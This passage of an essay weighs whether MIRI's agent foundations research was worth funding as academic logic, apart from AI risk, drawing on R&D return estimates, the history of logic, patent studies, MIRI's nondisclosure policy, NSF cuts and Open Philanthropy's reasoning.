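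It also assumes that research pays off at once. If the benefit arrives *D* years late, it is multiplied by e^(−*dD*), where *d* is the discount rate minus the growth rate. Growth matters because a later improvement applies to a larger economy. Jones and Summers set *d* at 5%, a deliberately harsh rate. James Adams estimated in 1990 that academic research takes about 20 years to raise productivity in the relevant industry. A 20-year delay leaves 37% of the benefit, or $4.90.

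Some growth also has nothing to do with research. Workers get better with practice, and a Swedish ironworks at Horndal became more productive without new investment. Jones and Summers suggest multiplying the return by the share of growth that depends on investment. If that share is half, the return falls from $13.30 to about $6.65, or to $2.45 with the 20-year delay included. Separately, counting the new machinery that firms need before they can use new ideas can reduce the original $13.30 to $4.

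Other corrections raise the estimate, because official statistics probably understate growth and they miss most of the value of longer lives. Overall, Jones and Summers consider a return of $5 per dollar spent to be conservative.

The formula for delay matters a great deal for logic. With Jones and Summers's settings, the $13.30 falls to $1 after about 52 years, and research that takes longer to pay off loses money on average. But this limit depends heavily on the discount rate. The British government uses 3.5%, which raises the starting figure to $19 and lowers *d* to 1.7%, so research could take about 170 years and still break even.

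Jones and Summers combine public and private research, so their method can't show whether government funding has a higher or lower return than the average, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied government funding directly in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tracing what happened to productivity after every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five large US agencies. In the latest version, from December 2025, they put the return on nondefense research at 140% to 210%.

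The evidence favours public research in general, though Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) finds little consensus on how large the benefits are.

### From the average to one grant

None of these numbers is an estimate of the return on a grant to a few logicians in Berkeley. An average return covers all the research a country already does, but a funder needs to know the marginal return, or what one more dollar would bring.

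In the simplest growth models Jones and Summers discuss, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, so the next dollar returns as much as the average one. In models where extra researchers increasingly get in each other's way, the next dollar still returns between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how much today's discoveries help or hinder tomorrow's. But these results are for a dollar spread across the usual mix of American research, which is about 63% product development, 20% applied research and 17% basic research. Jones and Summers leave open which of these is most productive.

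They also argue for treating an uncertain project as roughly average. One study found that the partners of a prominent venture capital firm could hardly predict which of their start-ups would do well. If funders of basic research are equally bad at predicting success, the projects they turn down should be about as good as the ones they accept.

This is a fair argument for worrying a little less about which logician to fund, but a weaker one for funding logic as a whole. A funder who can't tell good logicians from bad ones may still have reason to think that logic benefits society less, or more, than vaccine research does. The argument also works only if the funder is guessing, and Open Philanthropy's reviews, though imperfect, were surely better than guesswork.

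Mathematicians' organisations have published figures for their own subject, but these are even further from what a funder needs. *The economic impact of mathematical research in Italy* (2026), from Italy's national research council (CNR) and mathematical union (UMI), puts the impact at about 34% of the national total, equivalent to all Italian industry and manufacturing. Its definition of mathematical research includes professionals who use mathematical methods as well as those who develop them. Such a figure shows how much of the economy involves mathematics, but it can't show how much would disappear if Italy had a few fewer mathematicians.

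The London Mathematical Society's *Maths* (2025) reports a similar estimate for Britain, where more than five million people in mathematical occupations produced £489 billion in 2024. It adds that 1% more such workers could be worth £5 billion a year, which is about 1% of the total. That would be right only if the extra workers were as productive as the existing ones and would otherwise have produced nothing. In the same analysis, mathematical workers were 27% more productive than others. If the extra workers came from other jobs and became 27% more productive, the gain would be closer to £1 billion.

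Arrow doubted that a public funder could do much better than to base its spending on past returns. Agent foundations is so young and small a field that it has hardly any. For such cases, Arrow advised starting with a wide variety of studies, since nobody yet knows which are promising, and dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in. This advice supports a small first grant to an unusual group much more strongly than it supports a large later one, unless the group's results have improved in the meantime.

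### How far is mathematics from a patent?

Another way to compare fields is to see which ones inventors use. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who also wrote with Summers, linked US patents to scientific papers through citations. A paper that a patent cites is one step away, any older paper it cites is two steps away, and so on. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports their main findings that 61% of patents lead back to a research article and that 80% of articles with at least one citation lead forward to a patent.

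Patents cite mathematics directly less often than any other field, according to Kellogg Insight, the research magazine of Jones's business school. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) compared six disciplines and also found mathematics papers the least likely to be cited in a patent. Genetics papers were the most likely, followed by pharmacology, engineering, biochemistry and physics.

A paper can be useful even when a long chain of work separates it from a patent. Engineers rarely cite the inventors of calculus, and if a logician's work improves a programming language that is later used to write software for a medical scanner, the scanner's patent may not credit the logician. Patents are a particularly poor measure for logic because patent offices generally don't protect abstract mathematics and universities give away much of the software that relies on it, including most proof assistants.

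A chain of citations from a patent to a paper is weak evidence that the invention needed the paper. Authors cite earlier work for many reasons, including politeness. If 80% of cited papers connect to some patent, a connection does little to distinguish important research from the rest.

The patent studies suggest that mathematics usually reaches the market through other research, so it probably takes longer than the 20 years that Jones and Summers use for basic research. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra delay is a serious disadvantage that only a large eventual benefit could make up for.

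### From logic to computers

Logicians usually defend their subject by pointing to history. Keith Devlin, a mathematician who began his career studying the axioms of set theory and large infinities, argues that pure research into esoteric topics can help bring about revolutions in society. Logic has some of the best examples of this.

In *The Laws of Thought* (1854), George Boole turned reasoning into algebra. Statements have the value 1 if they are true and 0 if they are false, "*x* and *y*" becomes the product *xy*, and "not *y*" becomes 1 − *y*. In 1937 Claude Shannon, then a master's student at MIT, noticed that electrical switches follow the same rules. Two switches in a row act as "and", because current gets through only if both are closed. Two side by side act as "or", because current gets through if either is closed.

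Engineers could now simplify a circuit on paper. Suppose one branch has switch *x* followed by switch *y*, and a parallel branch has another *x* followed by a switch that is open exactly when *y* is closed. The algebra gives *xy* + *x*(1 − *y*) = *x*, so a single switch can replace all four. Designers of digital chips still use Boole's algebra.

Alan Turing's 1936 paper answered a question from David Hilbert, who had asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any statement follows from the axioms of logic. To prove that there is none, Turing first had to define what counts as a mechanical procedure. He imagined a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and then a universal machine that can imitate any other from a description of it. In June 1948 a machine at Manchester became the first electronic computer to run a program stored in its own memory, just as a universal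 machine follows the description stored on its tape.

Bertrand Russell published a theory of types in 1908 to get rid of paradoxes such as the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. He sorted objects into levels and allowed a set to contain only objects from lower levels. In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began Automath, a language in which a computer could check proofs by checking types. The HOL family of proof assistants descends from a version of type theory that Alonzo Church published in 1940. Fallenstein and Kumar used one of these assistants for their paper on self-trust.

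| Idea | First technical use | Lag | $1 of benefit, discounted at 5% | The same at 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boole's algebra, 1854 | Shannon's circuits, 1937 | 83 years | 2 cents | 24 cents |
| Turing's machines, 1936 | Manchester computer, 1948 | 12 years | 55 cents | 82 cents |
| Russell's types, 1908 | Automath, 1967 | 59 years | 5 cents | 37 cents |

These lags run only to the first use, and wide use took longer. Two of the three exceed 52 years, after which research with an average payoff is no longer worth its cost at the higher discount rate. But these payoffs were larger than average. If Boole's algebra was worth even $1 billion to the engineers of 1937, then at 5% it was worth about $16 million in 1854, enough to pay a professor's salary in Cork for a very long time. Research in logic costs little, so a rare and late success can still cover the expense.

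It is harder to say how much later the technology would have come without the logic. In the mid-1930s Akira Nakashima, an engineer in Japan, worked out much the same algebra of switches as Shannon, apparently before he learned of Boole's algebra. If engineers could invent the algebra when they needed it, Boole's book may have saved them only a few years. Historians disagree about how much Turing's paper influenced the builders of the first computers. ENIAC, an American electronic computer completed in 1945, was built because the military needed artillery tables.

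Russell developed his theory of types to remove a contradiction, and in 1908 there was no software for anyone to check with it. In agent foundations, MIRI's researchers also worked on paradoxes of self-reference, but with a specific use in mind. If the history of logic is a guide, the most valuable use of their work may be one they never considered, so their plans for it are poor evidence of its value either way.

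### The forgotten failures

People remember Boole, Turing and Russell because their ideas turned out to be useful, so judging all research in logic by them is survivorship bias. Jones and Summers make the same complaint about economists' case studies. A famous 1958 study of hybrid corn found a benefit of at least $7 for each dollar of research, but hardly anyone writes case studies of crops that failed.

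A history of the successes in logic can't show whether funding the field was worthwhile, because the return also depends on how many programmes were funded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funders paid for 1,000 programmes at $10 million each, and three eventually produced benefits worth $1 billion each in the money of the time. The funders spent $10 billion and society got back $3 billion. With the same three successes from only 100 programmes, society would have tripled its money.

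Research on neglected papers can have the same flaw. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) examined 389 physics papers that other scientists ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite. Patents cited 62 of them, or 16%, compared with about 4% of scientific publications in general. On average, the first such patent came 13.7 years after the paper. The sample contains only papers that scientists eventually rediscovered, and most ignored papers stay ignored, so the difference doesn't show that obscure papers are four times as useful as ordinary ones.

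A fair sample would have to start from a list made before the results were known. Researchers could take every article in the first volume of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, from 1936, or every grant a science agency made for logic in 1960, and follow each to the present, including those that led nowhere. A list of grants would be better, since it would show what the money bought. They would then have to estimate the value of each use and how much later it would have come without the original work.

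Ahmadpoor and Jones came closer to this than the historians or the study of neglected physics, because they started from a huge body of papers without selecting the successful ones. But their figure of 80% excludes papers that nobody cited, which must include most of the failures, and it doesn't measure the value of the links.

Without such a sample, a funder can reasonably believe that logic research has sometimes paid for itself many times over, but can't reliably estimate its rate of return. The historical cases are good evidence that research on paradoxes can be useful, but they give little reason to think that the next $1 million spent on logic will do as well as $1 million spent on something else.

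### A public good has to be public

Research returns more to society than to whoever pays for it because other people can use the results for free. Arrow noticed that a firm could profit from basic research only by keeping the results from its competitors, which he thought would make everyone's research less efficient, since each new project should build on everything already known. Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research generally belongs in universities and public laboratories because they are used to making their findings fully public.

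In November 2018 MIRI chose the opposite policy, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares explained in MIRI's *2018 update* that staff would release most results only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as covering "our research overall". Some agent foundations work still came out. In a fundraising appeal from about the same time, MIRI listed several recent public results, though it called them "relatively small" compared with two papers it had not yet released.

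Soares gave several reasons for keeping MIRI's research private. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from research. Few outsiders would have benefited anyway, since machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction. The staff also found that they thought more freely in private. Many had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and their discussions ranged more widely at closed retreats.

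They worried that an insight into safe AI might also help people build powerful AI sooner. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make the computer faster. Insights like that would be safe to share. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble.

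Nelson and Soares agreed that nobody can predict what basic research will lead to, but they drew opposite conclusions. Nelson wanted open publication because the unexpected uses of science are so often valuable, while Soares wanted delay because one of them might be catastrophic. Who is right depends on how bad the worst uses are. The argument for delay rests entirely on the case for AI risk, so anyone who sets that case aside loses the main reason for secrecy and still has to weigh its drawbacks.

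Soares also compared MIRI's current work to the journal of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares argued that most scientists could safely wait for MIRI's equivalent of the equations. But Maxwell had Faraday's observations to work from because Faraday published them in the Royal Society's journal over more than 20 years, rather than holding them back until they were in better order.

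MIRI acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks. Soares expected it to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism from people elsewhere, and raise money, since donors would see less of what they were paying for. He called losing collaboration with outside researchers on the same problems "a real cost". He also mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, in which a program has to approve its own successor. He wrote that the paper would be out "soon", then added, "Or, at least, eventually." The solution could have been one of the programme's best contributions to logic, but only if other logicians could read it.

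Open Philanthropy awarded about $10.4 million of its $14.6 million after MIRI announced the policy. That money paid for some public research, including Garrabrant's finite factored sets, which appeared in 2021. Researchers can also take ideas with them when they leave, as Arrow observed of employees who change firms. But on academic grounds, the public results have to make up for whatever stayed private. If a quarter of the money went to work that others could read, that work would have had to return $4 per dollar for the grants as a whole to break even. Jones and Summers's conservative estimate for research in general is $5 per dollar.

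## Would anyone else have paid for this work?

Public agencies do pay for mathematical logic, but not much. *Foundations* (2018), a long-running call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), offers $2.3 million for about 30 awards in set theory, proof theory and the other traditional branches of logic. The average award is about $77,000, though that includes conferences as well as research. The American Statistical Association's *FY26 NIH, NSF, and AHRQ Budget Developments* (2025) puts the budget of NSF's whole mathematics division at about $248 million a year, so the logic call is just under 1% of that. In 2020 MIRI spent more than three times what the call offers, although much of its spending went on software.

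These figures understate what the public spends on logicians. Universities pay professors' salaries, so a logician with a permanent post can keep proving theorems without a grant. Grants mostly pay for students, junior researchers, travel and conferences.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

For 2026 the White House proposed cutting the budget of NSF's mathematics division by 77%, to $56.8 million. According to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026), Congress instead cut NSF's total budget by 3% and told the agency not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level.

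Grants fell anyway. Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* reports that NSF had awarded $32 million in mathematics by 21 May 2025, against a ten-year average of $113 million by that date. A year later, grants had only partly recovered. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the number of mathematics awards was more than 30% below the 2021–24 average with three weeks of the financial year left. NSF was planning a similar reduction for 2027.

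It is hard to tell how much of the cuts fell on logic. The listings site Sweetspot shows the same $2.3 million and 30 awards for 2024, so the advertised figure probably doesn't reflect them. In August 2026 NSF merged most of its mathematics programmes into one call. *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs* (2026) offers $200 million for 400 to 600 awards, an average of $333,000 to $500,000, and gives no separate sum for logic.

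Research on choice and behaviour has done worse. The Association of American Universities counted 38 awards from NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences at one point in the 2026 financial year, compared with an average of 357 by the same point in 2021–24. The president's budget for 2027 would close the directorate.

Physics Today reports that NSF's managers had orders to hold back new grants even for proposals that had passed peer review, so the cuts don't measure the quality of the research. A donor who cares only about logic can look for projects that experts have already approved and the government has not paid for. The American Mathematical Society did something like this in 2025, when it offered $1 million to mathematics programmes that had lost federal money or were still waiting for it. Anyone who funds agent foundations on academic grounds today has to believe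 it is better than those projects, which is a harder test than Open Philanthropy's grants would have faced between 2016 and 2020.

### Other funders of logic

In Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) lists 56 grants with some connection to logic or combinatorics. It assigns £12.9 million of their value to those two subjects. The equivalent figure for AI technologies is £374 million. These figures are total grant values, not yearly budgets. UKRI, EPSRC's parent body, says in *Logic and combinatorics* that it groups the two subjects together because both are small.

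The European Research Council makes fewer but much larger awards. *ERC Consolidator Grant 2025* (2025), from France's national research organisation, CNRS, gives the limits as €1.5 million for early-career researchers, €2 million for mid-career researchers and €2.5 million for established ones, usually over five years. A logician could hire a small team with one of these grants, but would have to compete for it with researchers in every other field.

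The John Templeton Foundation, an American philanthropy best known for funding research on religion and character, has also funded logic. In 2011 it gave $242,195 to a project led by Solomon Feferman of Stanford, one of the leading logicians of the time. The foundation describes the project as three years of research on systems of axioms that mathematicians can keep extending, with exchange visits, articles and a book. In the same year it gave $66,999 for reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs, and $52,071 for a project at Bristol on the limits of mathematical knowledge. It also gave a Romanian institute $73,691 to bring together AI, game theory and decision theory, which sounds a lot like agent foundations.

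Templeton's grants have since grown. Northwestern University's *Templeton Foundation's Research Grants* puts the recent average at $1.4 million. In 2026 Carnegie Mellon University received $2.2 million from the John Templeton Foundation to study how mathematicians find and understand proofs. The foundation says the project centres on three postdoctoral researchers, one of them in mathematics, logic or computer science.

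Feferman's project cost Templeton about $81,000 a year, so the $1.25 million a year that Open Philanthropy promised MIRI in 2017 could have paid for 15 like it. The comparison is a little unfair to MIRI, which had to cover full salaries and rent, but it shows how far a donor's money goes in a subject where universities already employ most of the experts.

### Who works on agent foundations now?

Arb Research publishes a yearly survey of technical AI safety. Its 2025 edition lists ten papers and at least eight researchers under agent foundations, without an estimate of the total headcount. Closely related entries add:

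- one to ten people on "tiling agents", the problem of how a program can trust its successor
- one to ten on "natural abstractions", a theory of how different minds arrive at the same concepts
- three on a mathematical theory of learning agents led by Vanessa Kosoy

Some names appear more than once, so a fair guess is 10 to 30 people. If 20 people cost $150,000 each, the field spends about $3 million a year, close to what NSF's call for logic offers. By comparison, Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people adjust the behaviour of existing models through further training and 100 to 200 reverse-engineer neural networks.

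The survey names no funder for agent foundations or tiling agents. The compilers may have missed one, since they spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and were not specialists in most of the topics. The known funders of Kosoy's group are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, and two British public bodies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the AI Security Institute, which also gives grants to outside researchers through its Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving is the former Open Philanthropy, so that funder has not left the field completely.

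There is more money for research on how AI agents interact. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences offered up to $10 million to academic and independent researchers. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) sets out four priorities:

- realistic test environments
- the science of how large groups of agents behave
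- systems that let agents establish their identity and reputation and make commitments
- ways to monitor agents and limit the harm they do

Someone working on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code could plausibly apply under the heading of commitments, but a proposal on whether a formal system can trust its own proofs would have little chance of being funded.

Small donors support some of the rest. Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS*, from about 2024, explains a $25,000 gift to PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for researchers from other disciplines who want to work on AI safety. Kidd, who helps run MATS, a larger training programme, reported that the big AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. Kidd liked speculative basic research but admitted not knowing how to evaluate it and preferred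 to leave that to experts. Small funds can move quickly, but they rarely have the staff to judge a new theory in logic.

Kidd's report fits agent foundations. Open Philanthropy made its last large grant to MIRI in 2020, and the 2025 survey found few institutional funders. The report doesn't fit interpretability, which by 2025 had hundreds of researchers and plenty of support, including from Coefficient Giving. Funders also didn't cause most of the decline in agent foundations. MIRI closed its agent foundations team only three years after receiving its largest donation ever, so a shortage of money probably didn't cause the closure.

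### Does a dollar do more in a small field?

Advocates of neglected causes argue that the first researchers in a field take the best problems, so each further researcher adds less. This can be modeled simply by assuming that every doubling of a field's budget brings the same benefit. The value of spending *S* dollars is then *k* × log *S*, and the next dollar is worth *k* / *S*, where *k* stands for how important the field's problems are and how easily money can solve them.

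An extra $1 million raises log *S* by 0.288 in a field that spends $3 million a year and by 0.0033 in one that spends $300 million. If *k* is the same in both, the money does about 86 times as much good in the smaller field. The larger field's problems would have to be about 86 times as valuable to make up for this.

The formula fails for very small budgets because it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable in any subject, including ones that deserve no funding. A field with very few people may also lack referees, supervisors and anyone to argue with, so the tenth researcher could easily be worth more than the third.

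A bigger difficulty is that *k* and *S* are probably related. If funders have already divided their money so that the next dollar does equal good everywhere, then *k* / *S* is the same in every field. A field with a hundredth of the money has a hundredth of the *k*, and neglect is no advantage. The argument works only if other funders have misjudged the field or have different goals from the donor.

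In the AI-risk case, a donor could expect to find good opportunities that science agencies had ignored, because in 2016 those agencies were not trying to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. In the academic case, a donor who simply loves logic has no such reason to expect them, because NSF wants the same thing. If NSF's experts had little interest in agent foundations, that donor would need to know why.

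### Unpromising, or between disciplines?

Perhaps specialists looked at the problems and found them dull. A more optimistic explanation is that no specialist was responsible for looking. Logical induction combines a question from philosophy, a notion of proof from logic, limits on computing time from computer science and the idea of a trader from finance. A panel of set theorists could reasonably refer such a proposal to computer scientists, who could reasonably refer it to philosophers.

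There is some evidence that logic has this problem. UKRI finds it hard to say how many logicians Britain has, because they are spread over departments of mathematics, philosophy and computer science. It also says it wants to encourage new research where mathematical logic meets computer science, so at least one public funder has noticed the gap. That doesn't show how much it has spent on such research.

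The history of the individual problems is mixed. Game theorists had worked on the grain of truth problem since 1993, and computer scientists had studied programs that read each other's code, so academics were studying both subjects long before MIRI took them up. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's reviewer thought only about 20 people were ready to start a project on self-trust in proof assistants, which needs two rare skills. "Inductive Coherence" supports the pessimists. One of its reviewers was already studying decisions with limited computing power, the gap the paper was supposed to fill. That reviewer liked the general area but found the paper's problem unexciting.

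A direct test would be to apply for public money with a project on logical uncertainty that never mentions AI risk. In its 2026 call, NSF says that proposals "need not promise a near-term product". It accepts applications from nonprofit research laboratories as well as universities, allows projects that span several programmes and now lists AI among the applications of logic that it will fund. Three or more outside experts usually read each proposal. A rejection alone would mean little, because so many good proposals go unfunded, but the reviews would be informative. They would support the pessimistic explanation if the experts understood the proposal and thought the question minor, and the optimistic one if each expert liked the part they understood and suggested sending the rest elsewhere.

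A donor could also advertise a modest fund for a list of open problems and see who applies. If many able logicians apply, lack of money has probably been holding them back. If hardly any do, even with a good salary on offer, they presumably have better things to work on. The advertisement should describe the problems without the vocabulary of AI safety, which might attract or put off people for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

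The best evidence available now comes from researchers who use MIRI's ideas without being paid to. The Google team and the other researchers who took up reflective oracles in 2025 did so for their own work on ideal agents, which suggests that mainstream funders had undervalued at least this one result.

### Institute, university, fellowship or prize?

Even if the research deserved money, a grant to MIRI was only one way to provide it. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute held an open competition for research grants, funded mostly by Elon Musk. Nearly 300 people or teams applied and 37 projects won. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to roughly $6 million of Musk's money because there were more good proposals than his share could cover, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The average award was therefore a little under $200,000. Grantees had to report their progress once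 a year.

One of the 37 was a MIRI project led by Benya Fallenstein, and "Logical Induction" acknowledges a grant from that year's competition. So the Future of Life Institute paid for part of MIRI's best work in logic before Open Philanthropy funded the research directly. But the institute, like Open Philanthropy, gave the money because of AI risk, so this isn't evidence that an ordinary academic funder would have done the same. Open Philanthropy thought some of the winners could probably have found money elsewhere, but it was far from sure that most could.

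The competition's organisers told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and they limited overheads, the share a university keeps for buildings and administration, to 15%. Some applicants considered withdrawing because the application was so long for so little money. A few strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected this was one reason.

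Overheads can greatly reduce the share of a grant that goes to research. A $100,000 grant leaves about $87,000 for research if a university adds 15% to the direct costs, but only about $65,000 if it adds 55%. Some of the difference pays for things that an institute would have to buy separately, such as libraries, offices and accountants. A university also provides supervisors and colleagues who will notice mistakes. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought supervisors would make a substantial difference to a graduate student's results.

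Researchers at an institute have more freedom than those at a university, because they don't have to teach, apply for grants every two years or choose problems that a journal will recognise. But the institute is also free to change its plans, and a donor who has given general support can't object. MIRI's donors ended up paying for a software project and for research that MIRI kept private. Both would have been less likely at a university, where students and junior staff need publications to get their next job. For someone who values logic for its own sake, that pressure to publish is mostly a good thing, even though it produces many forgettable papers.

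Fellowships are a compromise. PIBBSS brings in experienced academics from other fields, and Kidd counts Martín Soto's work on decision theory among its successes. But MATS lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and Kidd thinks that people who can connect theory with experiments need one or two years of support. Nora Ammann, who co-founded and led PIBBSS, was not entirely happy with its research in the first two years. In a reply to Kidd, Ammann argues that people doing theory alone can't tell whether they are making progress, and that many attractive ideas came to nothing because nothing forced anyone to test them on a real system. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had relied much on quick feedback. In pure logic, researchers can check whether a proof is valid, but that doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

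A donor who offers a prize doesn't have to choose the right person in advance. The donor pays only for success, has no overheads to negotiate and can insist that the winner publish the solution. MIRI once proposed offering $5 million in prizes. Prizes work best when the goal is clear and entries are easy to check. In 2012 Templeton gave $60,000 to Marcus Hutter for the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, in which entrants try to compress a large sample of Wikipedia into the smallest possible file, and anyone can check a file's size. The grain of truth problem would also have suited a prize, because Kalai and Lehrer had stated it precisely more than 20 years before anyone solved it.

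Much of agent foundations is less suitable for prizes. If Soares is right that the hard part of logical induction was finding the question, nobody could have written the rules for a prize beforehand. Prizes also leave the risk with the researcher. Someone with a 10% chance of winning $1 million after three years of work has an expected income of about $33,000 a year, and will most likely get nothing. A young logician with rent to pay usually can't afford to try, though a salaried professor can.

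A donor with purely academic aims could have started most cheaply by funding a few postdoctoral posts in departments that already had a good logician, along with prizes for already clearly stated problems. The case for an institute is strongest for people whose question is unusual and hard to explain to a hiring committee. Scott Garrabrant and the other inventors of logical induction may well have been such people. They worked full time at an institute, but they also had a grant for a particular project and put their results online for anyone to check. When Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2017, it could have kept that arrangement for agent foundations and paid for the software separately.

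## How much of the case is left if AI risk is set aside?

Suppose a donor is certain that AI will never cause a catastrophe but likes to support good research. Most of the reasons Open Philanthropy published for its 2016 grant would matter little to this donor.

| Reason for the grant | What is left without AI risk |
|---|---|
| The reviews might have underrated MIRI's research, which traditional funders were unlikely to support | Something, but a surprise in logic is worth less than one that prevents a catastrophe |
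| MIRI would bring more people, with less usual views, into AI safety | Nothing |
| MIRI's research might improve | About half: Open Philanthropy had hopes for logical induction and for the machine learning agenda |
| MIRI wrote early and at length about giving machines the right values | Nothing |
| MIRI had helped to start other projects, and might do so again | A little: one was SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers |
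| MIRI shared Open Philanthropy's values and could spend money on AI risk at once | Very little |
| MIRI's senior staff had given a lot of time to the review | All of it |

Paying for staff time is the only reason for the grant that does not depend on AI risk at all, and Open Philanthropy wrote that this would not justify the full $500,000. The chance that the reviewers were wrong would also interest a donor who likes logic, but Open Philanthropy gave it special weight because it considered AI risk an outstanding cause that few people worked on full time.

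Setting AI risk aside also weakens some of the objections. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject of safety, and it worried about MIRI's lack of experience with machine learning. Neither matters much if the work is judged as logic. MIRI's limited contact with universities, which also worried Open Philanthropy, would matter more.

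Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) still bases its argument for MIRI's potential value partly on how much MIRI's work differed from other research on AI safety, even though the larger grant that year followed a favourable review of a mathematical paper.

### How MIRI chose its problems

MIRI did not ask for money to follow its curiosity either. The essay "MIRI's Approach" explains that MIRI's researchers looked for problems by asking what they would still be unable to do if the challenge were far simpler. One such simpler challenge is programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible.

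If the goal were only to get a high score in a game, unlimited computing power would be enough. The computer could treat every possible program as a hypothesis about the game, discard those that disagree with its observations, and choose the moves that the remaining programs predict will score best. It wouldn't need to examine how these programs work inside, because it could read off the score directly. Diamond can't be read off this way, so the computer would have to find the carbon atoms inside its model of the world and keep track of them even after learning that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write a program that could do this, even with unlimited computing power.

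Philosophers of science have long asked how a concept can survive a change of theory, so they could be interested in this problem without caring about AI. MIRI had a different motive and kept only problems that mathematicians could work on now, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to a machine. A logician with no interest in AI might accept the first condition and perhaps a version of the second, but the third would exclude most of logic.

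MIRI wanted theory because it did not think testing would be enough. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit used its circuit board tracks as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation had left out radio waves. MIRI expected a machine smarter than people to find many more solutions its designers had not thought of.

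MIRI came closest to an academic defence in *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the conclusion to *Embedded Agency*. It presents the problems as intellectual puzzles and skips the argument about whether AI developers need the answers. It recommends curiosity as a working habit, because people who think only about practical impact are tempted to build on shaky assumptions. But it adds that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for choosing these problems. MIRI ultimately chose them because future developers might try to build powerful systems while still confused about what an agent is.

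### Dewey's estimate

Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy made more of the comparison with basic science than MIRI did. In an essay in 2017, Dewey explained that he and his colleagues had put a lot of effort into writing down a detailed case for agent foundations. None of their attempts captured MIRI's views well, so he fell back on a simple argument:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to correct it once it is powerful enough.
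2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even small mistakes could be catastrophic.
4. Researchers should therefore try to understand reasoning and decision-making deeply before anyone builds such a system.

Dewey thought this made agent foundations a kind of basic science. He mentioned Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell, Albert Einstein, Alan Turing and the game theorist John Nash, who all worked on something that seemed unexplained and found important truths nobody could have predicted. Like the famous successes in logic, these examples leave out everyone who puzzled over something and found nothing important.

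Dewey estimated a 20% or so chance that agent foundations would significantly help people build safe AI if it became a mature field while little other safety research was done. He had found no case of a complete theory of ideal reasoning helping anyone design or repair a real AI system. The closest example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was promising. He also thought a good basic science of AI would have won more supporters among AI researchers.

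He then lowered his estimate to about 10%, because other research might make agent foundations unnecessary. He was most hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, a formal theory would add little.

Dewey's opinion of MIRI's decision theory was much higher. He was "pretty sure" that it was a very significant step forward for philosophy. He based this mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously, partly on the absence of good objections, and a little on his own reading. He knew that few other philosophers supported the theory, which he attributed to social barriers and poor communication. The absence of objections ended two years later, when MacAskill published his critique, with its example of the bomb. Still, no other published judgement from Open Philanthropy's staff supports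 the academic case as strongly.

But Dewey did not offer it as a reason to fund MIRI. He brought it up to test whether AI researchers might be ignoring good work for similar social reasons, and decided that they probably weren't. His reasons for funding agent foundations were about safety:

- A 10% chance of significant help was worth having, and hardly anyone else would pay for it.
- MIRI could turn more money into more research, whereas other safety projects also took up a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.
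- Dewey respected MIRI's researchers, and thought it would be a mistake to put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was as low as 1%.

However, most AI researchers had little interest in agent foundations, so it was a poor way to attract them to safety work. Dewey wanted the subject to have enough funding to find out whether it was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

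### The replies

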